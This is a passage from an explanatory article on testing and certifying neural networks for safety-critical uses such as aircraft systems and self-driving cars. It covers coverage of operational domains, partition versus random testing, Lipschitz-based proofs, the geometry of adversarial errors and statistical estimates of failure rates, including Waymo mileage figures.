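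EASA and Collins Aerospace proposed a related check in their ForMuLA report of April 2023. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, the proposal is to divide the ODD into subspaces and check that each contains enough examples. This is a better criterion than a single test per cell, but the report does not specify the size of the subspaces. Its practical example, according to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The demonstration used only combinations of two categories, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and the team judged the result by looking at the distribution.

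A doctoral project from 2026 would bring similar checks to driving data. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe proposes to describe the ODD as a set of scenarios and match every recorded image to them. A data set would have to include every scenario, with a minimum number of examples of each, and follow a suitable distribution. Rabe plans to apply this method to public driving data sets such as KITTI and nuScenes but has no coverage figures yet.

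### Measuring distance and density

Some researchers measure coverage without dividing the domain into cells. Stefani and colleagues summarise Hirschle and colleagues' comparison of such methods. The simplest is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the tests. It gives a clear boundary but does not measure how the tests are spread inside it. In the braking example, the hull of four tests at the corners of the rectangle of distance and visibility would cover 100% of the domain, with no test in the middle. The hull also becomes hard to compute when there are many parameters.

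A tester can instead draw a sphere around each test and measure how much of the domain the spheres fill. The result depends heavily on the radius, and the data don't determine which radius is right. In the braking example, with a radius of 100 m, a test at 90 m of visibility would count as covering the fog below 50 m, where the network fails. The measure can also exceed 100%, for instance when spheres near the edge extend beyond the domain.

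Hirschle and colleagues prefer kernel density estimation, which represents each test as a smooth bump and adds the bumps together. Regions where the total is low have few tests nearby. This works better with many parameters and helps testers decide where to test next. But the tester still has to choose the width of the bumps, which raises the same difficulty as choosing the radius, and the method gives no natural point at which coverage is complete.

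Weissensteiner and colleagues group similar driving scenarios into clusters so that testers can run fewer scenarios. According to Stefani and colleagues, this process does not account for complex interactions between parameters. A cluster of seemingly similar scenarios could therefore contain one in which an unusual combination of conditions causes a failure.

All these measures avoid the arbitrary edges of cells, but each relies instead on an assumption about how far a test result extends. A list of missing cells is cruder but easier to act on, because an engineer can write a new test for each entry.

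### Conditions missing from the list

A coverage count cannot reveal a condition that nobody listed. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) measured how much such an omission can matter. Their network marks railway track and other objects in images taken from the front of trains and trams. The data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, such as types of object and weather, a coverage of 99.7%.

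The weather labels included sun, rain and cloud but not fog. Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images and ran the network again. Its score for how well the areas it marked overlapped the correct ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The images were otherwise the same, so the fog must have caused the drop, although real fog might have a larger or smaller effect. In a second experiment, with a network that recognises stop signs, the labels did not include snow. Adding artificial snow raised the share of stop signs the network missed from 3.33% to 32.6%.

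Sahu and Carlan also warn that a single image is enough to cover a pair, and that a program looking for gaps may suggest combinations that hardly ever occur, such as sun, snow and a rainbow together. The expert review that EASA expects therefore has to add what is missing and remove what makes no sense.

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and other engineers working with NASA, Thales and Airbus try to describe how data and an ODD can fail to match. Their example is the take-off phase of a flight, which they specify by altitude and Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound). The specified range ends at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that during take-off. If the product is also meant for cargo aircraft, the range is wrong, and tests can cover all of it and still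 miss take-offs that will happen in service.

Their example also omits a parameter, air temperature, which the designers did not know to include. An input of Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft lies well inside both ranges, but on a warmer day than those in the training data it can lead the network to give a response suited to Mach 0.225. This is a "novelty" in EASA's sense, and Kaakai and colleagues point out that the system may be unable to detect it in operation.

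Data preparation errors can also distort a coverage count. Kaakai and colleagues describe a recording at 20,000 ft, outside the take-off range, that a scaling mistake turns into 2,000 ft. They call such a point an "inlier" because it now looks like ordinary data. A coverage tool would mark the cell at 2,000 ft as covered even if nobody had tested there. Testers should check at least some of the data behind a coverage figure, especially in cells with only one or two points.

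NASA reaches a similar conclusion in its advice to the US aviation regulator. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines completeness much as EASA does, but calls it "internal" because it assumes that someone has identified all the domain's characteristics. The paper treats coverage of the ODD as only partial support for internal completeness.

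To look for missing parameters, they suggest exploring the ODD systematically, much as aircraft engineers search for hazards, and tracing its parameters to the requirements. Every requirement should refer to at least one parameter, and every parameter should appear in at least one requirement. For VerticalCAS, a requirement that the pilot must have time to follow the advice would depend on how quickly pilots react. Reaction time is not among the five variables, so a test suite could cover all 55 million cells using only pilots who respond at once.

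## Mathematical results on what a finite set of tests can prove

Even if engineers list every condition that matters and run a test in every cell, they try only a few of the inputs in each cell. The results apply to the whole domain only if the result for one input shows how nearby inputs behave. Computer scientists have studied when this holds since the 1970s, at first for ordinary programs. A tester needs to know either that all the inputs in a cell pass or fail together, or how fast the output can change as the input changes.

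### Cells in which all inputs pass or all fail

In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) call a cell homogeneous if its inputs all pass or all fail. One test is enough to show which is true of a homogeneous cell, so if every cell is homogeneous, one test per cell covers the whole domain. In the braking example, the cell with distances from 10 to 12 m and visibility under 50 m is homogeneous, because every input in it fails. The cell from 10 to 20 m in the same visibility range is not homogeneous, because the network passes a test at 15 m but fails at 11 m.

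The question goes back to *Toward a theory of test data selection*, in which Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) asked what conditions a rule for choosing tests must meet for a passed suite to prove a program correct. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May summarise Goodenough and Gerhart's answer as two properties. A rule is reliable if the program either passes every suite the rule allows or fails every one. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one allowed suite can reveal it. If a rule has both properties, passing one allowed suite proves the program correct, because any error would make some allowed suite fail, and then every allowed suite would fail.

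A rule can easily have one property without the other. The rule "test only when visibility is above 500 m" is reliable for the flawed braking network because every such suite passes, but it is not valid because no such suite can reveal the flaw. The rule "test any ten inputs" is valid because some sets of ten include a close obstacle in fog, but it is unreliable because most sets don't. According to Zhu and colleagues, Weyuker and Ostrand showed that every rule has at least one of the properties for any given program. If a rule is not valid, none of its suites reveals an error, so they all give the same result and the rule is reliable. *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) proposed working instead with "revealing" subdomains, which Hamlet and Taylor call homogeneous cells.

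Howden found in 1976 that no computable rule satisfies both of Goodenough and Gerhart's requirements. His result concerns programs in general. A typical neural network is much simpler than a program can be, because it runs a fixed sequence of sums and simple functions. A proof for a particular network is therefore still possible, but it requires some fact about the network beyond the test results.

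Hamlet and Taylor show why perfect cells don't supply that fact. For the braking network, a tester could divide all inputs into four homogeneous cells by what the requirement demands (the network must brake, or may do either) and what the network does (it brakes or it doesn't). Hamlet and Taylor describe such a division as "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". The network meets the requirement if the "must brake but doesn't" cell is empty. But the tester can't pick a test from that cell without already having found a failure, and failing to find one doesn't prove that the cell is empty.

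In practice, engineers can only believe that their cells are homogeneous, which Cheng and Yan call "believed equivalence". They can always split a cell to separate a failure from the passes, but only after they have found the failure some other way.

### One test per cell compared with random tests

Even imperfect cells might be better than none. The baseline is random testing, which ignores the cells and draws the same number of inputs uniformly from the whole domain. If a share θ of the domain fails, n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n.

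Suppose a domain is divided into 100 equal cells and a tester can run 100 tests. All the failures are in one cell, but the tester doesn't know which.

| Share of that cell that fails | One test in each cell | 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 63% |
| Half | 50% | 39% |
| A tenth | 10% | 9.5% |
| A thousandth | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When the whole cell fails, θ is 1%, and 100 random tests miss it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Random testing puts two or three tests in some cells and none in others, which placing one test in every cell avoids. When only a thousandth of the cell fails, a test in that cell will still usually miss the failing part, and the division into cells doesn't help with that.

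With the braking network's 200 cells of 10 m by 50 m, one test per cell has a 20% probability of finding the failure, compared with 18% for 200 random tests. If the testers had defined a cell covering 10 to 12 m in dense fog, one test in that cell would have been certain to find it. Spreading tests over cells helps when the cells match the region where the system fails, which testers seldom know in advance.

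Hamlet and Taylor came to a similar conclusion by simulation. They repeated and varied an experiment by Duran and Ntafos, who had been surprised to find little difference between random and partition testing. In the variations that kept to the original model, random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. In the case Duran and Ntafos had studied, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 cells. Making the failing cells less homogeneous reduced the effectiveness of partition testing less than Hamlet and Taylor had expected. It fell by at most 22% when they let the failure rates of those cells vary between 20% and 100%, instead of between 90% and 100%. Putting more tests where failures were likely made a much clearer difference.

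They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates tests on the parts of a program that have failed before, that someone changed late or that a designer feels uneasy about. A neural network has no such parts, but testers could apply the same idea to conditions that are rare in the training data or that caused trouble in an earlier version. These conclusions depend on how the simulations generate cells and failures. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) disputes them, arguing that some earlier claims about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect.

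*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) replaced the simulations with an analysis. If all cells have the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. The two methods are equally likely to find one when every cell contains the same share of failures.

Partition testing can do far worse than random testing when the cells are unequal in size. Suppose one of the 100 cells makes up half the domain, and failures fill 1% of the domain, all of it inside that cell. The failures then fill 2% of the cell, so its single test has a 2% chance of finding one, while 100 random tests have a 63% chance. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, describe the remedy of allocating tests in proportion to cell size. The large cell would then get 50 of the 100 tests,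 raising the chance of finding a failure to 64%. They report that, under certain conditions, this is the only allocation that beats random testing regardless of where the failures are.

But as the example suggests, the guaranteed gain can be small. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) cites a study of published programs in which the testers divided the domain into as many equal cells as they had tests. They were about 7.5% more likely to find a failure than with random testing.

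Proportional allocation conflicts with the earlier advice to make cells narrower where a small change matters more. With one test per cell, narrow cells get more tests for their size than wide ones. This helps if the failures are in the narrow cells. Leung and colleagues describe a proof that partition testing does at least as well as random testing if cells with higher failure rates also get more tests for their size. The tester doesn't need to know the rates, only to rank the cells correctly, but a wrong ranking can make the suite worse than random testing.

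The time each test takes also matters. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) compares random testing with a systematic tester that is given perfectly homogeneous cells and tests each exactly once. The goal is to reach cells that together contain 90% of all inputs. If a random test takes 10 ms, systematic tests must take less than 41 ms each, including the analysis needed to find the cells, or random testing is expected to reach the goal sooner. This limit matters more for a small network that can process millions of stored inputs in a few seconds than for flights or closed-track drives, where choosing each test's conditions carefully adds little time by comparison.

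These comparisons are about finding any failure, but Hamlet and Taylor thought partition testing was the only way to target rare catastrophic failures, because a tester can define a cell for a feared event. For the desert fleet, a cell for close obstacles in fog guarantees at least one test of that condition, which a sample of ordinary driving would almost never include.

### Proving a whole cell from one test

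A limit on how fast the network's behaviour can change lets a tester prove that a cell is safe. The tester needs a safety margin g(x), a number that is zero or more if the requirement holds at input x and negative if it doesn't. Suppose the braking network scores "brake" and "don't brake" and outputs whichever scores higher. For distances under 20 m, g can be the score for "brake" minus the score for "don't brake". The proof depends on the size of the margin, so a pass or fail result wouldn't be enough.

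Now suppose that g changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. Mathematicians call such an L a Lipschitz constant. For any tested input x and any other input y,

> g(y) ≥ g(x) − L × distance(x, y)

If the test at x shows a margin of at least m, then g(y) cannot fall below zero as long as y is within m/L of x. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the points within m/L of x form a cube centred at x with half-width m/L. If such cubes cover the domain and every centre has a margin of at least m, the requirement holds at every input. A finite number of passed tests, together with the value of L, then proves the absence of failures, which Dijkstra said testing alone could never do.

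The difficulty is the number of tests. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that the domain is a unit cube, and take L = 10 and m = 0.5. The half-width is 0.05, so each cell is 0.1 wide and each input needs 10 of them. With n inputs this makes 10^n tests:

- 100 for two inputs
- 100,000 for five
- 10 billion for ten
- 10^784 for a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels

If each test has a margin of exactly 0.5, it proves the requirement for only 1/10^n of the volume, so fewer than 10^n tests leave part of the domain unproved, however they are arranged. The tester needs even more tests if L is known only for straight-line distance. In 784 dimensions, the corner of a cube is 28 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is, so the cells would have to be 28 times narrower.

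Larger margins reduce the work considerably. A test with a margin of 2 proves a cube four times as wide, which has 1,024 times the volume when there are five inputs. Testers can therefore start with large cells and split only those where the margin is too small. But margins shrink near the boundaries where the network's decision changes. If the braking network switches to "don't brake" at exactly 20 m, its margin falls to zero there, and the cells generally have to get smaller and smaller towards that boundary. A network that keeps braking up to 25 m is easier to prove safe, but it sometimes brakes needlessly. Inputs with no natural distance between their values, such as the nine options for previous advice in VerticalCAS, need a separate set of tests for each value.

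### Finding a usable L

The proof fails if the assumed L is too small. Suppose a tester assumes L = 10 for the braking network, with distance scaled so that 100 m counts as 1. A test at 9 m in fog shows a margin of 0.5. The formula then implies that the network is safe within 0.05, or 5 m, of the test point, so the tester concludes that it brakes correctly up to 14 m. But the network fails at 10 m. The margin drops from 0.5 to below zero over a scaled distance of 0.01, so the true L is more than 50.

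A tester can't get a safe L by measuring how much g changes between test points. The steepest change in the sample is only a lower limit on L, because g could change more steeply between two points that nobody compared. Estimating L from tests therefore brings back the original problem of untested inputs. Someone who measured L only in clear weather would probably make the mistake in the example.

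A safe value for L has to be calculated from the network's weights. The simplest method is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, then multiply these factors together. The product is never less than the true L, but it can be far greater. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer can stretch a difference by a factor of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true L is 1. After ten such pairs, the product is over a million and the true L is still 1.

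Multiplying the layers' bounds makes L too large because it assumes that the difference one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. If L is four times too large, the cells must be four times narrower, and a network with five inputs needs 1,024 times as many tests. A separate L for each part of the domain is often smaller, because a network that changes sharply near one boundary may be almost flat elsewhere, but the tester then has to prove each of these bounds. Formal verification uses solvers that examine a whole region at once, without listing its points.

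Describing the domain with fewer numbers can also reduce the number of tests needed. In Yang and Rinard's simulated road, the camera's offset and angle determine all 1,024 pixels. With L = 10 and m = 0.5, a grid over these two numbers would need 100 tests, compared with 10^1024 for a grid over the pixels. However, L then has to account for the camera as well as the network. This can make L much larger, because a slight turn of the camera can change a pixel at the edge of the road's centreline from dark to bright.

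### Errors close to most inputs

The covering argument needs a region free of failures around every test. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies how large such a region can be if the network makes a few errors. It uses an artificial task in which the inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere a point is on. The right answer is always clear, so there is no oracle problem, and points on each sphere are evenly distributed.

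For any network that is wrong on 0.1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is provably no more than about 0.14.

The figure can be checked with a short calculation. A point on the inner sphere is a list of 500 numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the average square is 1/500 and the typical size of one number is 1/√500, or 0.0447. Over random points, each number closely follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.0447. If all the errors lie in a cap, a round patch at one end of the sphere where the first number is larger than some height h, the cap covers 0.1% of the sphere. Only 0.1% of a normal distribution lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so h = 3.09 × 0.0447 = 0.138. A random point has a first number near 0, so moving it about 0.138 along the sphere takes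 it into the cap.

Gathering the errors into a cap is also the best case. An older theorem in geometry establishes that, among all error sets of a given size, a cap is the farthest from the other points on average. Scattering the errors would only bring them closer. (The proof sketch in the paper's appendix contains an extra factor of √2, which would give about 0.2, but the authors' check with a million sampled points agrees with the formula without it.)

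*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives the typical distance between two random points on a high-dimensional sphere as √2 times the radius, which is 1.41 here. An error is therefore about ten times closer than another random point. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a random point would be about 1.3 away, on average, from a cap covering 0.1% of the surface. In 500 dimensions, almost all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as the pole, so a cap containing even a small share of the points must extend nearly to the equator. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for any set on the sphere that is not too small.

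Reducing the error rate moves the errors away only slowly. Doubling the average distance to 0.28 would require the edge of the cap to be 6.18 standard deviations out, which corresponds to an error rate of about one in three billion.

Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 50 million points and then tested it on 20 million new ones without finding an error. They did find errors when they searched by moving step by step along the sphere in the direction that made the network's answer worse. These errors were on average 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart, so a random test suite of that size leaves gaps about seven times as wide as the average distance to an error.

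The researchers also trained a simpler network that rotates the 500 inputs, squares them, multiplies each square by a coefficient, and decides based on the sum. It makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1, and otherwise it is wrong on some inputs. After training on a million points, it passed 20 million tests although more than half of its coefficients were outside this range, because the wrong coefficients cancel out on a typical input. Checking the coefficients showed that the network makes errors, which the tests had not revealed. When they trained the same network on a constant supply of new points, every coefficient ended up in the correct range, so errors are not inevitable on this task. The theorem only means that if there are errors, most inputs are close to an input that the network gets wrong.

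An error can be close to a typical point and still be unlikely to occur by chance. A step of 0.14 from such a point reaches the cap only if it goes almost straight towards it, so a step in a random direction nearly always leaves the answer correct. The result therefore matters most for requirements that apply to every input, or where an attacker chooses the input, and much less for estimating the failure rate in normal use.

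On the sphere, the theorem also implies that if the average distance to the nearest error is more than 0.14, the error rate is below 0.1%. A tester could therefore prove the low error rate by proving that the distance is large enough. But finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer and colleagues note, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their own search can miss the nearest error, so it may overestimate the distance.

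### Real inputs are not a sphere

The main objection is that real inputs don't spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that real data may be closer to a structured surface, or manifold, within the space of all inputs. Such a surface can have far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels, because a change in lighting, position or shape alters many pixels together.

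Gilmer and colleagues tested their result on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images in the collection. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Another network, which other researchers had trained to resist small changes to the image, had a higher error rate of 1.4%, but the estimated distance to its errors was 5.0. The sphere theorem therefore doesn't carry over to these images, because a network can be less accurate and still have its errors farther away.

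The difference arises because points on a sphere vary equally in all directions, while about 100 of the 784 directions account for most of the variation among the digits. The researchers placed their set at the far end of the direction in which the images vary most, well away from most of the images. No trained network has errors arranged like that, so the example disproves a general theorem for MNIST but doesn't show where real errors lie. The figure of 5.0 is probably too high, because the search may have missed closer errors.

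Fewer dimensions weaken the concentration effect. On spheres with 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was about 0.7, and below 100 dimensions the search found no errors, though there may have been some. Covering the domain also takes fewer tests, but still too many. If the images in a domain varied in only 20 dimensions, the earlier example would need 10^20 tests instead of 10^784, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion tests a second. The testers would also have to identify those 20 quantities and produce the right image for every combination of their values.

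## Statistical evidence: estimating failure rates from sampled tests

A tester who can't cover a domain can still estimate how often the network fails in it by sampling. The sampled tests can support the claim that failures are rarer than some rate, but not that there are none. The number of tests needed depends on that rate, not on the number of pixels or parameters, so a few thousand tests can support a claim about images for which a covering proof would need 10^784 tests. The claim applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and much of the disagreement about statistical testing concerns this condition.

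### What a run of passed tests supports

Suppose a network fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws N of those inputs independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, the tester looks for the p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

> (1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/N. After N tests with no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N.

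The flawed braking network fails on 0.1% of its input domain, so the probability that it passes 1,000 uniform random tests is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If it does, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%. That claim is true, but the network is still unsafe. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 tests with no failures, and this network would pass them all about 5% of the time. The 95% therefore describes how often the method avoids a false claim, not the probability that this network's failure rate is below the limit.

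The tests also have to be independent. A thousand consecutive images from a camera recording 30 images a second show about half a minute on one street in one kind of weather, so they are closer to one independent test than to a thousand.

The network must stay the same throughout testing. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the tests since then, because a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. His advice was for ordinary software, but it applies even more to a neural network, since retraining can change every weight. If the tester finds one failure in N tests and doesn't change the network, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N.

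Moderate failure rates are practical to demonstrate by testing. According to Littlewood, it takes 4,600 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives 4.61 million tests for one in a million. Ashmore's test system for a military control algorithm ran 320 tests a second on one processor core, including an automatic check of each result, so that many tests would take four hours.

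### Very low failure rates

Requirements for flight-critical systems are far stricter, often allowing at most one failure in 10^9 hours. The same formula applies to hours of operation, so supporting this rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that statistical methods cannot feasibly show that software meets the failure rates required of life-critical systems. They considered a system allowed a 10^-9 probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or about 10^-10 per hour. At that rate, one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units tested in parallel would take an average of 114 years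 to produce one. They also examined the shortcuts that engineers had proposed.

One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. But each remaining bug takes longer to find than the one before. According to the fitted curves, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

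Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing directly that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program meets the same failure rate. Neural networks trained on the same data are unlikely to fail more independently. If the training images contain no close obstacles in dense fog, all the networks may fail on such images.

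Faster testing is more promising for neural networks than it was for the flight software of 1993. A network that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so supporting a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour would take about 10^14 tests without a failure. Ashmore's system ran about a million tests a second per core when it skipped the checking, and a thousand such cores would finish in about 30 hours. However, the testers would need 10^14 independent inputs that match the frequency of conditions in use, including conditions that arise once in a billion hours. Nobody has observed such rare conditions often enough to know their frequency, so testers could not show that the inputs were representative, even if a simulator could run enough tests.

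Littlewood also reports a result from his 1993 paper with Lorenzo Strigini. After a system has run for some time without failing, an assessor can claim only a 50:50 chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. By this argument, a year without failure justifies only 50% confidence in a second failure-free year, and very little confidence in a thousand more.

Adding a backup can support a stronger claim than testing the main system alone. Littlewood considers a complex main system, which tests show fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and a backup simple enough to prove correct mathematically. If experts put the chance that the backup contains any fault at 1%, and this is independent of whether the main system fails, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. A hand-written rule could back up a braking network in the same way, provided that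 the rule receives the correct distance.

### How many miles a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars would take millions, if not billions, of miles. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on their report, demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

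The American robotaxi company Waymo has now driven about that far. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds 50 million miles a quarter. But this doesn't complete the test that Kalra and Paddock described. US crash data include a death after a collision with a Waymo car in September 2025, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The total also combines all software versions since 2019, so the latest version has driven only part of it. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

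Less serious crashes are more common, so estimating their rate takes far fewer miles. In response to the report, Bishop's *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016) pointed out that counting crashes instead of deaths would require only about a million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body for US car insurers, has since studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), it found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate implies about 64 crashes, which is enough to place it between roughly 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles if the crashes were independent.

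The results behind this average vary by place. In Austin, according to Clubic, the institute found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers areas with almost no snow, leaves out motorways and does not adjust for the time of day. Neither comparison is good evidence about safety in a snowy city.

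### When the tests differ from use

The limit on the failure rate can rise when the mix of conditions changes. If 1,000 tests pass and 10 of them were in fog, the failure rate is below 0.3% for a mix with 1% fog. In the worst case, any failures would all be in fog, so 30% of foggy inputs could fail (0.3% out of 1%). If the vehicle then operates where 20% of inputs are foggy, its failure rate could be 30% of 20%, or 6%, which is 20 times the original limit.

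In general, the tester divides each condition's share of use by its share of the tests and multiplies 3/N by the largest ratio. If a condition occurs in use but never in the tests, the ratio is infinite and the tests give no useful limit. The calculation also assumes that the fog in the tests resembles the fog in use.

A braking network passes a million tests sampled from a desert fleet, which gives an upper limit of three failures per million inputs on its failure rate there. At a foggy port, the same network fails on 2,000 inputs per million. Dense fog is 100,000 times as common at the port as in the desert. Multiplying the desert limit by that factor gives a limit of 30% for the port, which is valid but too high to be useful.

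To estimate a failure rate from sampled tests, testers need to know the operational distribution, and they often don't. Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, notes that a tester can use live signals for radar software or historical files for a payroll program, but that many programs have no such record. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the reactor protection software was tested intensively before licensing, but the tests did not represent real demands. Littlewood recounts that the assessors therefore couldn't calculate a failure rate from them. Experts instead weighed the evidence as a whole and accepted a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, although the original requirement was one in 10,000. Engineers ran a proper statistical test only after licensing.

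### Sampling by use or testing every condition

Some testers reject sampling by expected use and want every condition tested, however unlikely. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compared sampling by expected use with what they call debug testing, in which testers look for failures, often by testing each part of the domain.

The best argument for sampling tests according to use is that it tends to find the most frequent failures first, while a deliberate search can find many failures that hardly matter. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one large failure region, covering 1% of inputs in use, and five small ones of 0.1% each. The testers can run six tests and fix whatever fails. To reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less, they must find either the large region or all five small ones. In the deliberate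 search, each region lies in its own cell and each cell gets one test. The test in the large region's cell has a 1% chance of hitting that region.

| How the testers choose six tests | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By expected use | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| One per cell, certain to hit each small region | 100% | 100% |
| One per cell, 70% chance of hitting each small region | 99.8% | 17.6% |
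| One per cell, 50% chance of hitting each small region | 96.9% | 4.1% |

When testers who search for failures have a 50% chance of finding each small failure region, they almost always find something to fix but reach the goal less often than testers who sample inputs according to use. On average, searching still leaves a slightly lower failure rate, 1.24% compared with 1.44%. Sampling according to use also gives an estimate of the failure rate, which searching does not.

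The argument against sampling tests by how often inputs occur in use is that frequency doesn't measure importance. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the consequences of failures. A car that often brakes needlessly may have a higher failure rate than one that hits a pedestrian once in ten years, but it is less dangerous. Sampling by use would rarely test fog in a desert, even if every failure there were fatal. Hamlet adds that a large program may consist mostly of special cases, so success in one is no evidence about the others. Frankl and colleagues accept that once the remaining failures are extremely rare in use, deliberate search is the only method with any hope of finding them, although it can't show how reliable the system has become.

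A single passed test is very weak evidence about a cell. With N = 1, the exact formula rules out only failure rates above 95%. To show a rate below 0.1% in each of the braking network's 200 cells, a tester needs 3,000 tests per cell, or 600,000 in total. The same number of tests, sampled according to how often inputs occur in use, would give an upper limit of five failures per million on the overall failure rate.

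Stratified sampling is a partial compromise. The tester draws random tests within each of a few groups of conditions, called strata, and averages the failure rates, weighting each stratum by its share of operational use, as Zhao and colleagues do with cells. If 500 of the 1,000 tests are in fog, 500 are in other weather and all pass, the failure rate in use is below 0.6% with 95% confidence, whatever the share of fog. The average can exceed 0.6% only if the rate in at least one stratum does, and a network that fails that often in a stratum would pass all 500 of its tests less than 5% of the time. For the place with 20% fog, the 0.6% limit is a tenth of the 6% limit from the earlier mix.

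A team can also set a stricter limit for a stratum in which failures are likely to kill, and run more tests there. This seems better than either pure method for most safety requirements, because a single average can hide bad results in fog behind good ones in clear weather. But it works only with enough tests per stratum. If 1,000 tests are spread over 200 cells, each cell gets five, and passing all five rules out only failure rates above 45%. Showing a rate below 0.1% in each of the 76,416 cells that Stefani and colleagues kept for VerticalCAS would take 229 million tests, which is practical for a small network in simulation but impossible in flight.

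### Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator lets testers produce rare conditions as often as they like. Importance sampling is a way to do this and still obtain the failure rate in use. In the desert, one input in a million has dense fog, and the braking network fails on 2% of those, so testers who sampled by use would need 50 million tests on average to see one failure. With importance sampling, they proceed as follows:

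1. They draw 10,000 inputs, half of them in dense fog.
2. They run the network, which fails on about 100 of the 5,000 foggy inputs.
3. They give each failure a weight, which is the probability of its conditions in use divided by their probability in the tests. Here it is 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002.
4. They add up the weights and divide by 10,000. The result is 0.00000002, or one in 50 million, which is the correct rate.

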